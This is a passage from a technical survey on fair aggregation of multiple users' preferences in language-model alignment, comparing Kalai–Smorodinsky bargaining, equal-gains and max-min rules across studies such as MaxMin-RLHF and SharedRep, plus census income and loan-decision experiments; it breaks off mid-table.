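Δ is the smallest possible gain of any group, C is a constant, and r bounds the difference between estimated and true prediction error over all predictors and groups. Under the paper's conditions, r shrinks like 1/√n with n examples per group, and the result requires r to be below Δ/4. If we treat each user as a group, a user whose possible gain is 0.05 needs 400 times as much data as one whose possible gain is 1 for the same guarantee. Because Δ is the smallest possible gain, one user with little to gain weakens the guarantee for everybody.

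Smaller gains take many more samples to estimate with the same relative accuracy. If a user's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then 200 responses from the reference model and 200 from the specialist give an estimated gain with a standard error of 0.1, which is 10% of a true gain of 1. If the true gain is 0.05, reducing the standard error to 10% of it takes 80,000 responses from each model. More samples do not reduce errors in the reward model itself.

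These errors hardly affect the nearly satisfied user, since even 20% of a possible gain of 0.05 is only 0.01, but they harm the other users. If the estimate is 0.02 instead of 0.05, each small loss to the nearly satisfied user counts two and a half times as much as it should. Overestimates are also likely, because a specialist chosen for its high score on some data will usually look better on that data than it is. A user with nothing to gain may then appear to have a small possible gain. Scoring the specialist with a second reward model, fitted to choices that the operator held back, reduces this bias. A minimum value for the denominator would also limit the damage but, like a threshold for leaving users out, it would depend on each user's scale.

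Han and colleagues also prove that their rule leaves no group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available predictors. With estimated rewards, the same argument guarantees this for users only up to the estimation error. Neither guarantee carries over directly to a large language model. Han and colleagues warn that in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than the data can pin down, the usual measures of complexity stop working, which rules out the uniform convergence that their proof needs. The dependence on 1/Δ is still relevant, because it comes from the division, whatever the type of model.

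### One bargain or one for each prompt

Zhong and colleagues set each user's zero point separately for each prompt, either at the lowest reward any response could get or at the reward of a reference policy. They then calculate welfare for each prompt and average the results. This suits training, which processes prompts one at a time, and it removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. But it prevents users from accepting less reward on one topic in exchange for more on another.

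In the earlier example, user 1 valued getting their way at 9 on tax and 1 on poetry, and user 2 valued it at 1 on tax and 9 on poetry. Bargaining over each topic separately gave each user 50% of their best case, while bargaining over both topics together gave each user 90%.

Mixing the two approaches does worse than either. An engineer might divide each user's rewards by that user's *overall* possible gain, as in step 3, but then take the minimum separately on each prompt. On tax, the users' gains are equal when user 1 gets their way only one time in ten, because getting their way there is worth nine times as much to user 1 as to user 2. The same happens to user 2 on poetry. Each user mostly wins on the topic they care about less and ends up with 18% of their best case.

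Taking the minimum for each *response*, as DARC and RVPO do with their soft minimums, also loses the benefit of randomizing. In the running example, after dividing by the possible gains, the lower of the two users' scores is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. So training on a hard minimum would always give C, although mixing C with B raises the lowest fraction to 62%. Without C, the minimum would be zero for every response and the policy would have nothing to learn from, even though a coin toss between A and B gives each user half of their best case. The minimum therefore has to be taken after averaging over responses and prompts.

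Users may choose more consistently on some topics than on others, which could distort a bargain over all prompts, but the risk is small in this symmetric example. Even if both users care equally about tax and poetry, the trade gives each of them 50%, the same as splitting every topic. A stronger objection is that user 1 gets nothing on poetry. That may be acceptable for poems but not for medical answers, where the operator could set a minimum reward for each user and bargain over the rest.

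The operator must also decide whose prompts to average over. If user 1 asks only about tax and user 2 only about poetry, there is no conflict, and each can have their best case. Averaging over a common pool of prompts would create a conflict, because it would count user 1's opinions about poems that user 1 never requests. The operator can avoid this by calculating each J_i, d_i and m_i on the prompts that user i sends.

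### Strategic reports

Users who know the rule may try to influence the outcome through their choices. The equal-gains rule gives them a motive to seem indifferent by choosing more randomly than their preferences warrant. In the running example, user 1's true reward rises from 0.94 to 1.78 if user 1 halves all their reported rewards, and to 9.62, close to the maximum of 10, if they divide them by 100. If both users divide their rewards by the same number, the outcome doesn't change, but each still has a reason to divide by a larger number than the other.

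KS removes this trick, but users can still manipulate the rule by misreporting how much they value the compromise. User 2 can undervalue C, as user 1 did in the earlier case. If user 2 reports C as 0.25 instead of 0.5, the rule gives C about 65% of the time instead of 77%. User 2's true reward rises from 0.615 to 0.677, and user 1's drops from 6.15 to 5.16. The lie would be very hard to detect, because user 2 only has to pick C over D about 56% of the time instead of 62%, and B over C about 68% of the time instead of 62%.

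Exaggerating is risky, though. If user 2 reports C below 0.2, a mixture of A and B looks better than C, and the rule chooses between A and B by coin toss. User 2 then gets 0.5 on average, less than from telling the truth. The coin toss also happens if user 2 reports C as 0.25 while user 1 reports it as 6 instead of 8. Either lie alone would benefit the user who told it, but together they eliminate C and give the users (5, 0.5). To manipulate KS safely, a user needs to know a lot about the other's rewards.

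Binois and colleagues raise the same concern about KS in general, since a player can shift the outcome by reporting a nonlinear transformation of their objective. Their rank-based rule prevents this, so a user could shift the outcome only by misreporting which of two responses they prefer.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average reward, however much data it has. The proof of this bound treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only rules that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.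 The bound applies to average reward, so it doesn't directly limit the lowest fraction.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof methods in terms of menus. A method is strategyproof exactly when each user has a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other users' reports and always receives their favourite outcome from it. KS is not strategyproof, because user 2 gets an outcome worth 0.615 by reporting honestly but can get one worth 0.677 by changing their report. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly listing all strategyproof methods for users who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem.

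They do identify two kinds that work in their setting, where each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features. One holds a vote on each choice between responses and counts only which response each user prefers, so exaggerating doesn't help. The other is random dictatorship, which picks a user by lottery and serves that user alone. In the running example, a fair lottery gives A half the time and B half the time, for rewards of (5, 0.5). Like KS, it doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards. Ensuring honesty this way leaves each user with 50% of their best case instead of 62%, because no dictator ever chooses C.

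Payments can make a rule truthful without giving up the compromise, but the known constructions are for rules that maximise a sum. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, show that when training maximises the sum of rewards minus a penalty and nobody pays, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by claiming that its least favourite response is even worse than it is. They then charge each group the loss that its participation causes the others, which makes truthful reporting its best strategy. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, groups that exaggerated got a model they valued more, and the payments cancelled that advantage. Sun and colleagues explain that the method needs an objective that splits into one term per group. The objective of MaxMin-RLHF, the product of gains that the Nash solution maximises and the lowest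 fraction under KS do not split this way.

Park and colleagues also use charges. Their labellers report a probability distribution over answers instead of choosing one, and a suitable charge makes honest reports optimal under a rule that maximises total welfare. To charge most users of a language model, the operator would first have to introduce a payment system.

Approximate honesty is easier to achieve. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit each labeller's reward parameters separately and take the median of each parameter, which one extreme report can move only slightly. They also use cautious estimates and assume that the available policies can produce every combination of features within certain ranges. The most a labeller can gain by lying then shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and the policy approaches the highest average reward as both labellers and comparisons increase. *Beyond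 RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead limits what a group can gain from manipulation according to its true share of the population. Neither method maximises the lowest fraction, so an operator who wants either guarantee has to give up the KS outcome.

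## Training experiments: max-min objectives in language models

Experiments with max-min objectives in language models go back to 2022. Most use small models and simulated users. In the one experiment where people judged the results, maximising the minimum rather than the average made no reliable difference.

### Consensus statements rated by people

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had a language model write statements that a small group could agree on. People in Britain were placed in groups of four or five, and each person typed a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, used the opinions to draft 16 statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree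 with each draft, based on that person's opinion. A welfare function combined these predictions into one score per draft, and the group rated the draft with the highest score. The whole project involved 3,211 people in 746 groups.

The welfare functions come from the α-fairness family, which includes the average, the product and the minimum. Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between participants, but their training does not ensure this. Participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise choices before fitting the reward model. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores would fit those choices equally well. Such a constant can change which draft has the highest minimum score, but not which has the highest average. The constants may be similar across people because a single network scores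 everyone, but the fitting does not require them to be.

The main version of the system maximised the average. Participants preferred its statements to those of prompted, untuned versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, and preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time. The group started out divided on about half the questions, and in 41% of those cases at least one statement had everyone's agreement. The system also used what individuals wrote. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions were included.

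In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues compared the welfare functions and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. Their explanation is that maximising the average had already raised the lowest rating above that of the baselines. The design also left little room for a difference. Picking one of 16 drafts is a form of best-of-N sampling, which keeps the output close to what the model would write anyway. Picking by average score instead of at random had a fairly small effect (a regression coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning over prompting with examples), so two ways of picking were unlikely to differ much. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an objective shapes the whole of training.

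### Training on the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts the minimum into the training objective. The method first sorts users into groups with the expectation–maximization algorithm. The engineer chooses the number of groups and sets up one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every user to the reward model that makes that user's recorded choices most probable, refits each model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

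The algorithm then trains the policy in rounds. In each one, it estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the usual KL penalty. This version of the general algorithm in the previous section puts all the weight on one group at a time.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a lower bound on the harm done by a single pooled reward model. The bound concerns the difference between what a group would get from its own specialist policy and what it gets from the policy trained on pooled choices, both measured as reward minus penalty. For a group that makes up a share η of the population, the paper states that this gap is at least

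constant × ε(1 − η)/β².

With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which measures how differently they choose. The gap is therefore larger for small groups with unusual tastes. The proof first shows that pooling averages the groups' choice probabilities in proportion to their shares, which moves the fitted reward parameters away from the group's own by a distance at least proportional to ε(1 − η). It then shows that the gap is at least proportional to the *square* of that distance. The last line omits the square, so the argument supports only ε²(1 − η)². For a 10% minority with ε = 0.2, the factor falls from 0.18 to 0.03. The corrected bound still grows as the group shrinks.

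In what the paper calls an impossibility result for single-reward training, the gap is a shortfall from the group's ideal point. When groups want different things, any policy that serves everybody, including a max-min policy, falls short of some group's ideal. The theorem gives a reason to worry about pooling choices, but it supports using the Nash solution or the KS rule as much as it supports using max-min.

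The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write long, positive reviews. With the max-min method, it learned to write short, positive ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, and a harder test would use groups that want incompatible things.

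The second experiment came closer to that. It used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the users by following one-line instructions. In the first dataset, one group wanted answers that a schoolchild could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The second dataset contrasted concise answers with exhaustive ones, and the third contrasted friendly answers with unfriendly ones. The clustering step put every user in the right group after four rounds.

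A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices poorly when the groups were uneven in size. On the first dataset, its accuracy for the second group was 70% when the groups were equal, 49% when the first group was twice as large, and 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. Its accuracy for the first group rose only from 67% to 72%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 instructions with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, judged by each group's preferences.

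| Dataset (first group / second group) | Max-min | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild / PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / exhaustive | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 column, max-min raises the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. However, the max-min policy appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so this comparison changes the data as well as the objective. The middle column is the fairer comparison, and max-min beats it in all six cases, but by only 0.8 to 8 points. With 50 instructions, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points if each instruction counts once, so none of these differences is convincing on its own.

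It is also unclear whether the gains come from taking the minimum. If two groups disagreed about every pair of answers, their win rates would add up to 100. In the 10:1 column the sums are between 99.9 and 101, so those policies gained with one group about what they lost with the other. The sums are about 108 in the middle column and 110 to 118 under max-min, so these policies also improved something that both groups valued. Two reward models, each fitted to users who agree, may give a better training signal than one model fitted to contradictory choices. Training on the *average* of the two separately fitted rewards would distinguish these explanations, but the paper's baselines all use a single pooled reward model.

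### Which group counts as worst-off

MaxMin-RLHF applies the raw max-min rule to separately fitted reward models, so the arbitrary constant in each model can determine which group counts as worst-off, even though the paper presents the method as egalitarian. Suppose the reference model gives two responses, X and Y, equally often, and β = 1. Group A's reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y, while group B's is 0 for X and 4 for Y. A policy trained only on A's reward gives X 73% of the time. Under that policy, A's expected reward is 0.73 and B's is 1.08, so A is the worst-off and this is also the max-min policy. Now add 5 to all of A's rewards, which changes none of A's predicted choices. A's expected reward is then at least 5 under any policy, while B's is at most 4, so B is always the worst-off and max-min training produces a policy that gives Y 98% of the time.

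The level of a reward model's scores depends on how its last layer was initialized and how long it trained. Chakraborty and colleagues' win rates cannot show whether this distorted their training, because both groups did better than under the original model and the paper does not report how often each group had the lowest reward, which would have been easy to log. The win rates are still a sound measure, since they don't depend on any reward model's level or scale.

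Subtracting each group's average reward under the original Tulu2-7B, as the equal-gains rule does, would have removed the problem of levels and required only some sampling. Differences in noise would have remained, but they may matter less here than with people, because GPT-4 played every role and was perhaps about equally consistent in each.

### When the minority is small

A reward model for one group must be fitted to enough of that group's choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that the minority's results under MaxMin-RLHF got worse as its share fell. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. The max-min objective gives a group the same protection whatever its size, but an engineer who has few of that group's choices cannot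 tell what would protect it.

Their remedy assumes that groups with different tastes still have some in common. The method describes each response by a set of features and uses everyone's choices to learn a small number of shared traits, each a combination of features. A group's reward is a weighted average of these traits, with weights learned from that group's choices. The network therefore has one extra layer that all groups share, followed by a separate output for each group. They again train the policy for the group with the lowest estimated reward.

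Mukherjee and colleagues also state a theorem that the estimation error for every group shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole dataset. The theorem can't hold for every group as stated, because a single comparison from a group doesn't determine that group's weights, however many comparisons other people supply. Pooling can make the estimates of the shared traits accurate, but the estimate of a small group's weights still depends on that group's own data.

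In the main experiments, the researchers built each group's true reward from a formula, so they could measure how well the group fared. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority's reward was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%. The remaining 80% went to brevity for the majority and to elaborate, Socratic explanation for the minority. The models were a version of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table shows the minority's average true score.

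| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep does better than MaxMin-RLHF for the minority on reviews at every minority share. On mathematics, it does better at shares up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF does better at 15% and 20%. This may be because forcing groups to share traits helps when a group has little data but hinders once it has enough of its own. The paper's headline gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from mathematics at a 5% share, where the minority preferred SharedRep's answer to that of the policy trained on the true rewards 25% of the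 time, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF.

The mathematics results are erratic, though. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority scores 0.239 with a 1% share but only 0.137 with a 5% share, even though its reward model had more data at 5%. SharedRep's scores for the minority mostly fall as the minority grows. The paper's error margins for these scores are 0.002 to 0.004, which look far too small to cover the variation between training runs. Trusting the crossover would require several runs at each share.

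The paper judges the methods mainly by the minority's score, whereas max-min is about the *lowest* score, and the two can belong to different groups. On film reviews with a 1% minority, MaxMin-RLHF left the majority at 0.445, below the minority's 0.590. SharedRep raised the lowest score from 0.445 to 0.687, a much bigger improvement than the minority's scores suggest. In a third experiment, on assistant dialogues, the result went the other way. With a 1% minority, SharedRep raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. By the max-min standard, that is a failure. (The dialogue scores combine the outputs of two existing reward models, whose zero points are themselves arbitrary, so even this comparison between the groups is shaky.)

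MaxMin-RLHF may also have protected the wrong group in the film-review experiment. With the true rewards, the minority ended up slightly lower than the majority, at 0.808 against 0.848. With fitted rewards, MaxMin-RLHF left the majority lower at every share. Misidentifying the worst-off group would produce this pattern, but inaccurate reward models could too.

These experiments have another problem with scale. The simulated users always chose the response with the higher true score, so their choices contained no noise that could set the scale of the rewards. If a reward function ranks the responses correctly, multiplying all its values by a number above 1 always improves the fit, so the size of the fitted rewards depends on when training stops. The majority's reward model may have trained for many more steps than the minority's, which would give the majority larger rewards and less protection.

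### Lowest reward and highest entropy

Mukherjee and colleagues offer a way to identify the worst-off group without comparing rewards directly. They state a lemma that, under the max-min policy with a KL penalty, the group with the lowest expected reward is the one whose specialist policy has the highest entropy, i.e. spreads its probability most evenly over responses. This is plausible because a group whose rewards hardly differ between responses has a specialist that stays close to the reference model, and no response can give that group a high reward.

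In the example with responses X and Y, group A's specialist splits 73 to 27, with an entropy of 0.58, and group B's splits 98 to 2, with an entropy of 0.09. Group A is the worst-off at first, which agrees with the lemma. Adding 5 to A's rewards changes neither specialist, so the entropies stay the same, but B becomes the worst-off. The proof does not account for this because it drops each group's normalising constant, the number that makes the specialist's probabilities add up to one. These constants differ between groups and depend on the arbitrary levels of the rewards.

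The subtraction that Wang and colleagues use in MPO would make all the constants equal. The proof would still have a second gap, because it replaces an average over the max-min policy's responses with an average over the responses of each group's specialist. Only the second average is an entropy. The two averages are equal when the max-min policy is that group's specialist, as it is for A at the start of the example. They can differ when the policy compromises between groups, because it is then not the specialist for any group.

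The paper's estimate of how much data the method needs relies on this lemma, so the estimate is best treated as a conjecture until someone repairs the proof. Part of the estimated number of comparisons grows like 1/Δ⁴ when Δ is large enough, where Δ is the entropy gap between the worst-off group and the closest other group, so halving Δ multiplies that part by 16. Finding the worst-off group plausibly takes more data when another group is close to it. But a max-min policy often makes the lowest rewards equal, as the equal-gains rule does in the running example from earlier sections, and then no single group is worst-off.

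### Countries measured with the same formula

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) avoided much of the problem with reward scales by computing every group's reward with the same formula. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The surveys supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. The training was federated, meaning that each group kept its data and sent only rewards to a central server. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, had to produce a single set of scores for the possible answers, such as 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Each country's reward measured how closely those scores matched the distribution that a small local model predicted for that country.

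One of the measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in every country. No country's reward includes a hidden constant, so the minimum has a definite meaning, though whether a similarity of 0.9 satisfies people in Japan as much as people in Brazil is still a matter of judgement. Since the ideal point is 1 for every country, the KS rule would differ from raw max-min only through the disagreement points. With the original model's scores as those points, the rule would treat a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 in one country as equal to a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 in another, because each closes half the remaining distance to 1.

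Srewa and colleagues compared four ways of combining the countries' rewards on each question: the minimum, the maximum, the average and an adaptive method of their own. The adaptive method tracks how well each country has fared, as a score h, and gives the country a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). A country whose score is 0.1 lower than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight. The method then takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials of the weighted rewards. With many countries, the weights are small and the result is close to a weighted sum, which makes the method similar to the general max-min algorithm.

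Srewa and colleagues measured fairness with the index 1/(1 + v²), averaged over questions, where v is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. The adaptive method scored about 0.99 both with cosine similarity and with another measure of the distance between distributions. A model trained only on example answers scored between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the measure. They conclude that the adaptive method was consistently fairer than the alternatives and kept competitive average scores.

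The index measures only equality, so a model that served every country equally badly would score a perfect 1. The adaptive method also uses the index to decide when to switch to the plain average, which it does whenever the index is 0.9 or higher. That threshold allows a standard deviation of up to a third of the mean. A policy that has reached 0.99 is therefore training on the average, and any advantage over averaging must come from periods when the index was lower. Those periods may have been short for cosine similarity, because even poor matches often score well above zero.

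The paper's formulas also use two of the measures, the Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence, as rewards without a minus sign, even though both are lower when the match is better. If the formulas are taken literally, the minimum picks out the country that the model already matches best, and training makes that match worse. The code may well reverse the sign, but anyone who reuses the formulas should check.

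### Simulated users and the missing KS experiment

Simulated users are useful because the researcher knows what they want. Mukherjee and colleagues could compare every policy with one trained on the true rewards, and could set the minority's share at exactly 1%, which would be expensive with real volunteers. Such simulations can show that a method does not do what it is meant to do. The falling minority scores on film reviews are good evidence against fitting separate reward models for small groups, because a method that works poorly for users who follow a formula will probably work poorly for people.

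Success with simulated users is weaker evidence than success with real people. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, all the users in a group followed the same one-line instruction, so sorting them into two groups was much easier than it would be with people whose tastes overlap. GPT-4 both produced the training choices and judged the results, so any quirk in how it interprets "unfriendly" would help the trained policy win. Real preferences may also conflict less sharply than simulated ones. Bakker and colleagues recruited people for their diverse opinions, yet in about half the groups, the members were on the same side of the question.

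Experiments with simulated users don't measure what real people have at stake. The researcher chooses the formula for each group's reward and assumes that 0.6 for one group is worse than 0.7 for another. Because the experiment assumes comparable rewards, it cannot test whether rewards learned from people are comparable, and the choice between equal gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on that. It also cannot show whether people would accept the compromise or how they would behave if they knew the rule.

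None of these four experiments trains a model with the KS rule or subtracts a disagreement point from the rewards before taking the minimum. The KS applications described earlier, by Han and colleagues and by Binois and colleagues, concern predictors and the optimisation of several objectives, so they provide no direct evidence about language models.

A first test could mostly reuse what Chakraborty and colleagues already built. Each of their datasets has two groups, each with a fitted reward model, and the original Tulu2-7B can provide the disagreement point. Finding the ideal points would take two more training runs per dataset, one to train a specialist for each group within the same KL budget. The same two reward models could then be used to train four policies, under the average, raw max-min, equal gains and KS, so that any difference between the policies would come from the rule. Repeating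 the exercise with one group's rewards multiplied by 10 would show whether the KS policy remains unchanged, as it should algebraically, when training is approximate and the ideal points are estimated.

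## Tests on decision data: equal fractions against equal gains and equal losses

Outside language models, researchers have applied the KS rule to records of incomes, loans and medical treatment. The most informative test is a census study by Han and colleagues, in which the bargaining parties are groups of workers who share one income predictor.

### Fairness criteria as bargaining rules

Suppose one model predicts income for both men and women. Making it more accurate for men may make it less accurate for women, so choosing a model can be treated as a bargaining problem between the two groups. Han and colleagues define a group's reward as the negative of its average prediction error. The disagreement point is each group's reward under a baseline that predicts the average income for everyone, and the ideal point is each group's reward under the best model for that group alone.

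Machine-learning researchers had already proposed several criteria for this problem, and Han and colleagues show that each one matches a bargaining rule.

| Criterion | What it does | Bargaining rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Minimises the largest error of any group | Raw max-min |
| Maximin explained variance | Maximises the smallest reduction in error from the baseline | Equal gains |
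| Minimax regret | Minimises the largest excess over the error of a group's own best model | Equal losses |
| Maximin relative improvement | Maximises the smallest share of the possible reduction | Kalai–Smorodinsky |

Prediction error has no arbitrary constant like the one in a fitted reward, but raw max-min still has a similar problem. No model can predict all the variation in income, and one group may have more unpredictable variation than another. Suppose group A's error is 0.5 under its own best model, while group B's is 0.4 under the baseline. Group A is then the worst-off under any model that B would accept, so B's error has little effect on which model raw max-min selects. The other three rules subtract one error from another, which removes the unpredictable part.

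With a convex loss such as squared error, averaging two models' predictions gives each group an error no higher than the average of the two models' errors. The averaged model is therefore at least as good for every group as choosing between the two by coin toss, and Han and colleagues prove that every Pareto optimal point is achieved by a single model. Language models need the coin toss because a French answer and a Spanish one can't be averaged.

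### Incomes in fifty states

The data come from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. Han and colleagues predicted the logarithm of full-time workers' income from one feature at a time: age, education, whether the person was married, or whether they were the main householder. They divided each state's workers either by sex or into white and non-white. Fifty states, two divisions and four features make 400 cases. In each case they fitted linear models with 10,001 different weightings of the two groups' errors to trace out the frontier, then found the model that each rule selects.

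They also divided one group's possible gain by the other's. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. In only 27% of cases was the ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, which they count as near equal. In 26%, one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other. The table gives men's possible gain divided by women's, and white workers' divided by non-white workers'.

| Division and feature | Lowest | Median | Highest | States with a gap of more than two to one |
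|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age | 0.58 | 1.32 | 2.02 | 2% |
| Sex, education | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 4% |
| Sex, marriage | 0.71 | 1.62 | 2.18 | 14% |
| Sex, householder | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.81 | 6% |
| Race, age | 0.10 | 0.61 | 3.48 | 34% |
| Race, education | 0.15 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 12% |
| Race, marriage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 2.96 | 50% |
| Race, householder | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.85 | 86% |

In North Dakota, when the model predicts income from age, non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain as white workers. The equal-losses rule gives non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and white workers −74%. If the possible gains are 10 units and 1 unit, both groups end up about 1.8 units short of their best case, as the rule requires. But the model is now worse for white workers than predicting the same income for everyone. KS gives each group 57% of its possible gain.

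Equal gains errs in the other direction. White workers can gain at most 1 unit, so the rule gives them nearly all of it and does nothing to raise non-white workers' gain much above 1 unit out of a possible 10. Han and colleagues say this serves the non-white group poorly.

Other cases follow the same pattern. When the model predicts income from education in North Dakota, women have three times as much to gain as men, and equal losses gives women 58% of their possible gain and men −28% of theirs. When it predicts income from age in Hawaii, white workers have 3.48 times as much to gain as non-white workers, and equal losses gives white workers 78% and non-white workers 24%.

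KS selects the model that makes the fractions equal, so the 57% figures are not evidence for it. Han and colleagues say that this happens "by construction". A defender of equal losses could reply that the losses came out equal in North Dakota. The −74% figure is a stronger objection to the equal-losses rule, because it is hard to see why white workers should accept a shared model that is worse for them than no model.

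Group size gives a separate reason to prefer KS in this case. If nine workers in ten are white, roughly as in North Dakota, the average worker gains about 1.1 units under KS and 0.15 under equal losses. Equal losses would give the higher average gain if the group sizes were reversed, so this is not a general reason to prefer KS.

The 400 cases probably overstate how unequal the possible gains would be in practice, since few people would predict income from a single feature. Han and colleagues also tried all four features together in three states they had chosen for their large gaps. In California the ratio fell to 1.22 for sex and 1.14 for race. In North Dakota it was still 0.53 for sex and 0.32 for race, and in Hawaii it was 1.71 for race.

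Some of the inequality may also come from the baseline, although Han and colleagues interpret the ratios as showing how much better a feature predicts income in one group than in the other. The baseline predicts the overall average for everyone, while a group's own model can start from that group's average. In squared error, the possible gain is therefore the variance the feature explains plus the squared distance between the group's average and the overall average.

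Suppose 90% of workers are white and their average log income is 0.2 higher than that of non-white workers. The overall average is then 0.02 below the white average and 0.18 above the non-white average. This makes the second part of the possible gain 81 times larger for non-white workers, even if the feature predicts nothing. This may be why the smaller group has more to gain from age both in North Dakota, where it is non-white, and in Hawaii, where it is white.

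### When no group can lose

Han and colleagues guarantee that KS leaves no group worse off than the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group a fraction of zero, and KS picks the model with the highest minimum fraction, so that minimum cannot be below zero. The baseline is available in the census study because a linear model with a slope of zero predicts the same income for everyone.

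The same argument works for equal gains if we replace "fraction" with "gain". The guarantee is therefore a reason to choose KS over equal losses or raw max-min, but not over equal gains.

If the baseline is not available, a rule can still protect every group when some available model beats the baseline for all of them. Without such a model, some group may have to lose. Suppose an operator runs separate language models in two regions and wants to merge them. If the disagreement point is what each region has now, there may be no single model that serves both regions as well, and then no rule can protect both. If the disagreement point is the reference model, the baseline is always available, because the operator can leave that model unchanged, at a KL divergence of zero.

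The guarantee covers only group averages. White workers as a group could gain while older white workers lose, and a user whose tastes are unusual for their cluster could lose even if the cluster gains on average.

Han and colleagues also claim too much when they write that richer classes of models benefit all groups because of individual monotonicity. The condition protects a group only when the other group's best case stays the same, and adding a feature to a regression almost always improves both groups' best cases. One group can therefore lose when the analyst adds a feature, just as user 2 lost in the running example when response E became available.

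### A bank, an applicant and a regulator

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, apply KS, max-min and several other rules to the same learned rewards. Their main test uses records from the American lender Lending Club. For each applicant, the system can grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse. The bank, the applicant and a regulator each have a reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of decision and repayment.

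Vineis and colleagues wrote these rewards themselves. The bank's reward is highest when the borrower repays in full, and the applicant's depends mainly on getting the money. The regulator's reward balances financial stability against access to credit, especially for vulnerable applicants. The researchers added random noise to the rewards, then trained a model to predict each party's rewards for new applicants. A second model predicts repayment, and the two models together give each party's expected reward from each decision.

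Strategies that followed the repayment prediction or served a single party generally matched the actual outcomes best, while the compromise rules did better on demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups. Making the bank and the applicant more selfish sharpened this trade-off and made the decisions more conservative. In a second test, on home visits for infants, the parties were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent.

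The gain in parity is partly a result of the rules' design, since a rule that takes account of the regulator's reward will tend to favour vulnerable applicants. Vineis and colleagues plot the rules separately but discuss the compromise rules as a group. They do not report how often KS and max-min led to different decisions, or which did better on each measure.

An invented applicant shows how the two rules can disagree.

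| Decision | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Lowest reward | Lowest share of best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Grant less | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% |
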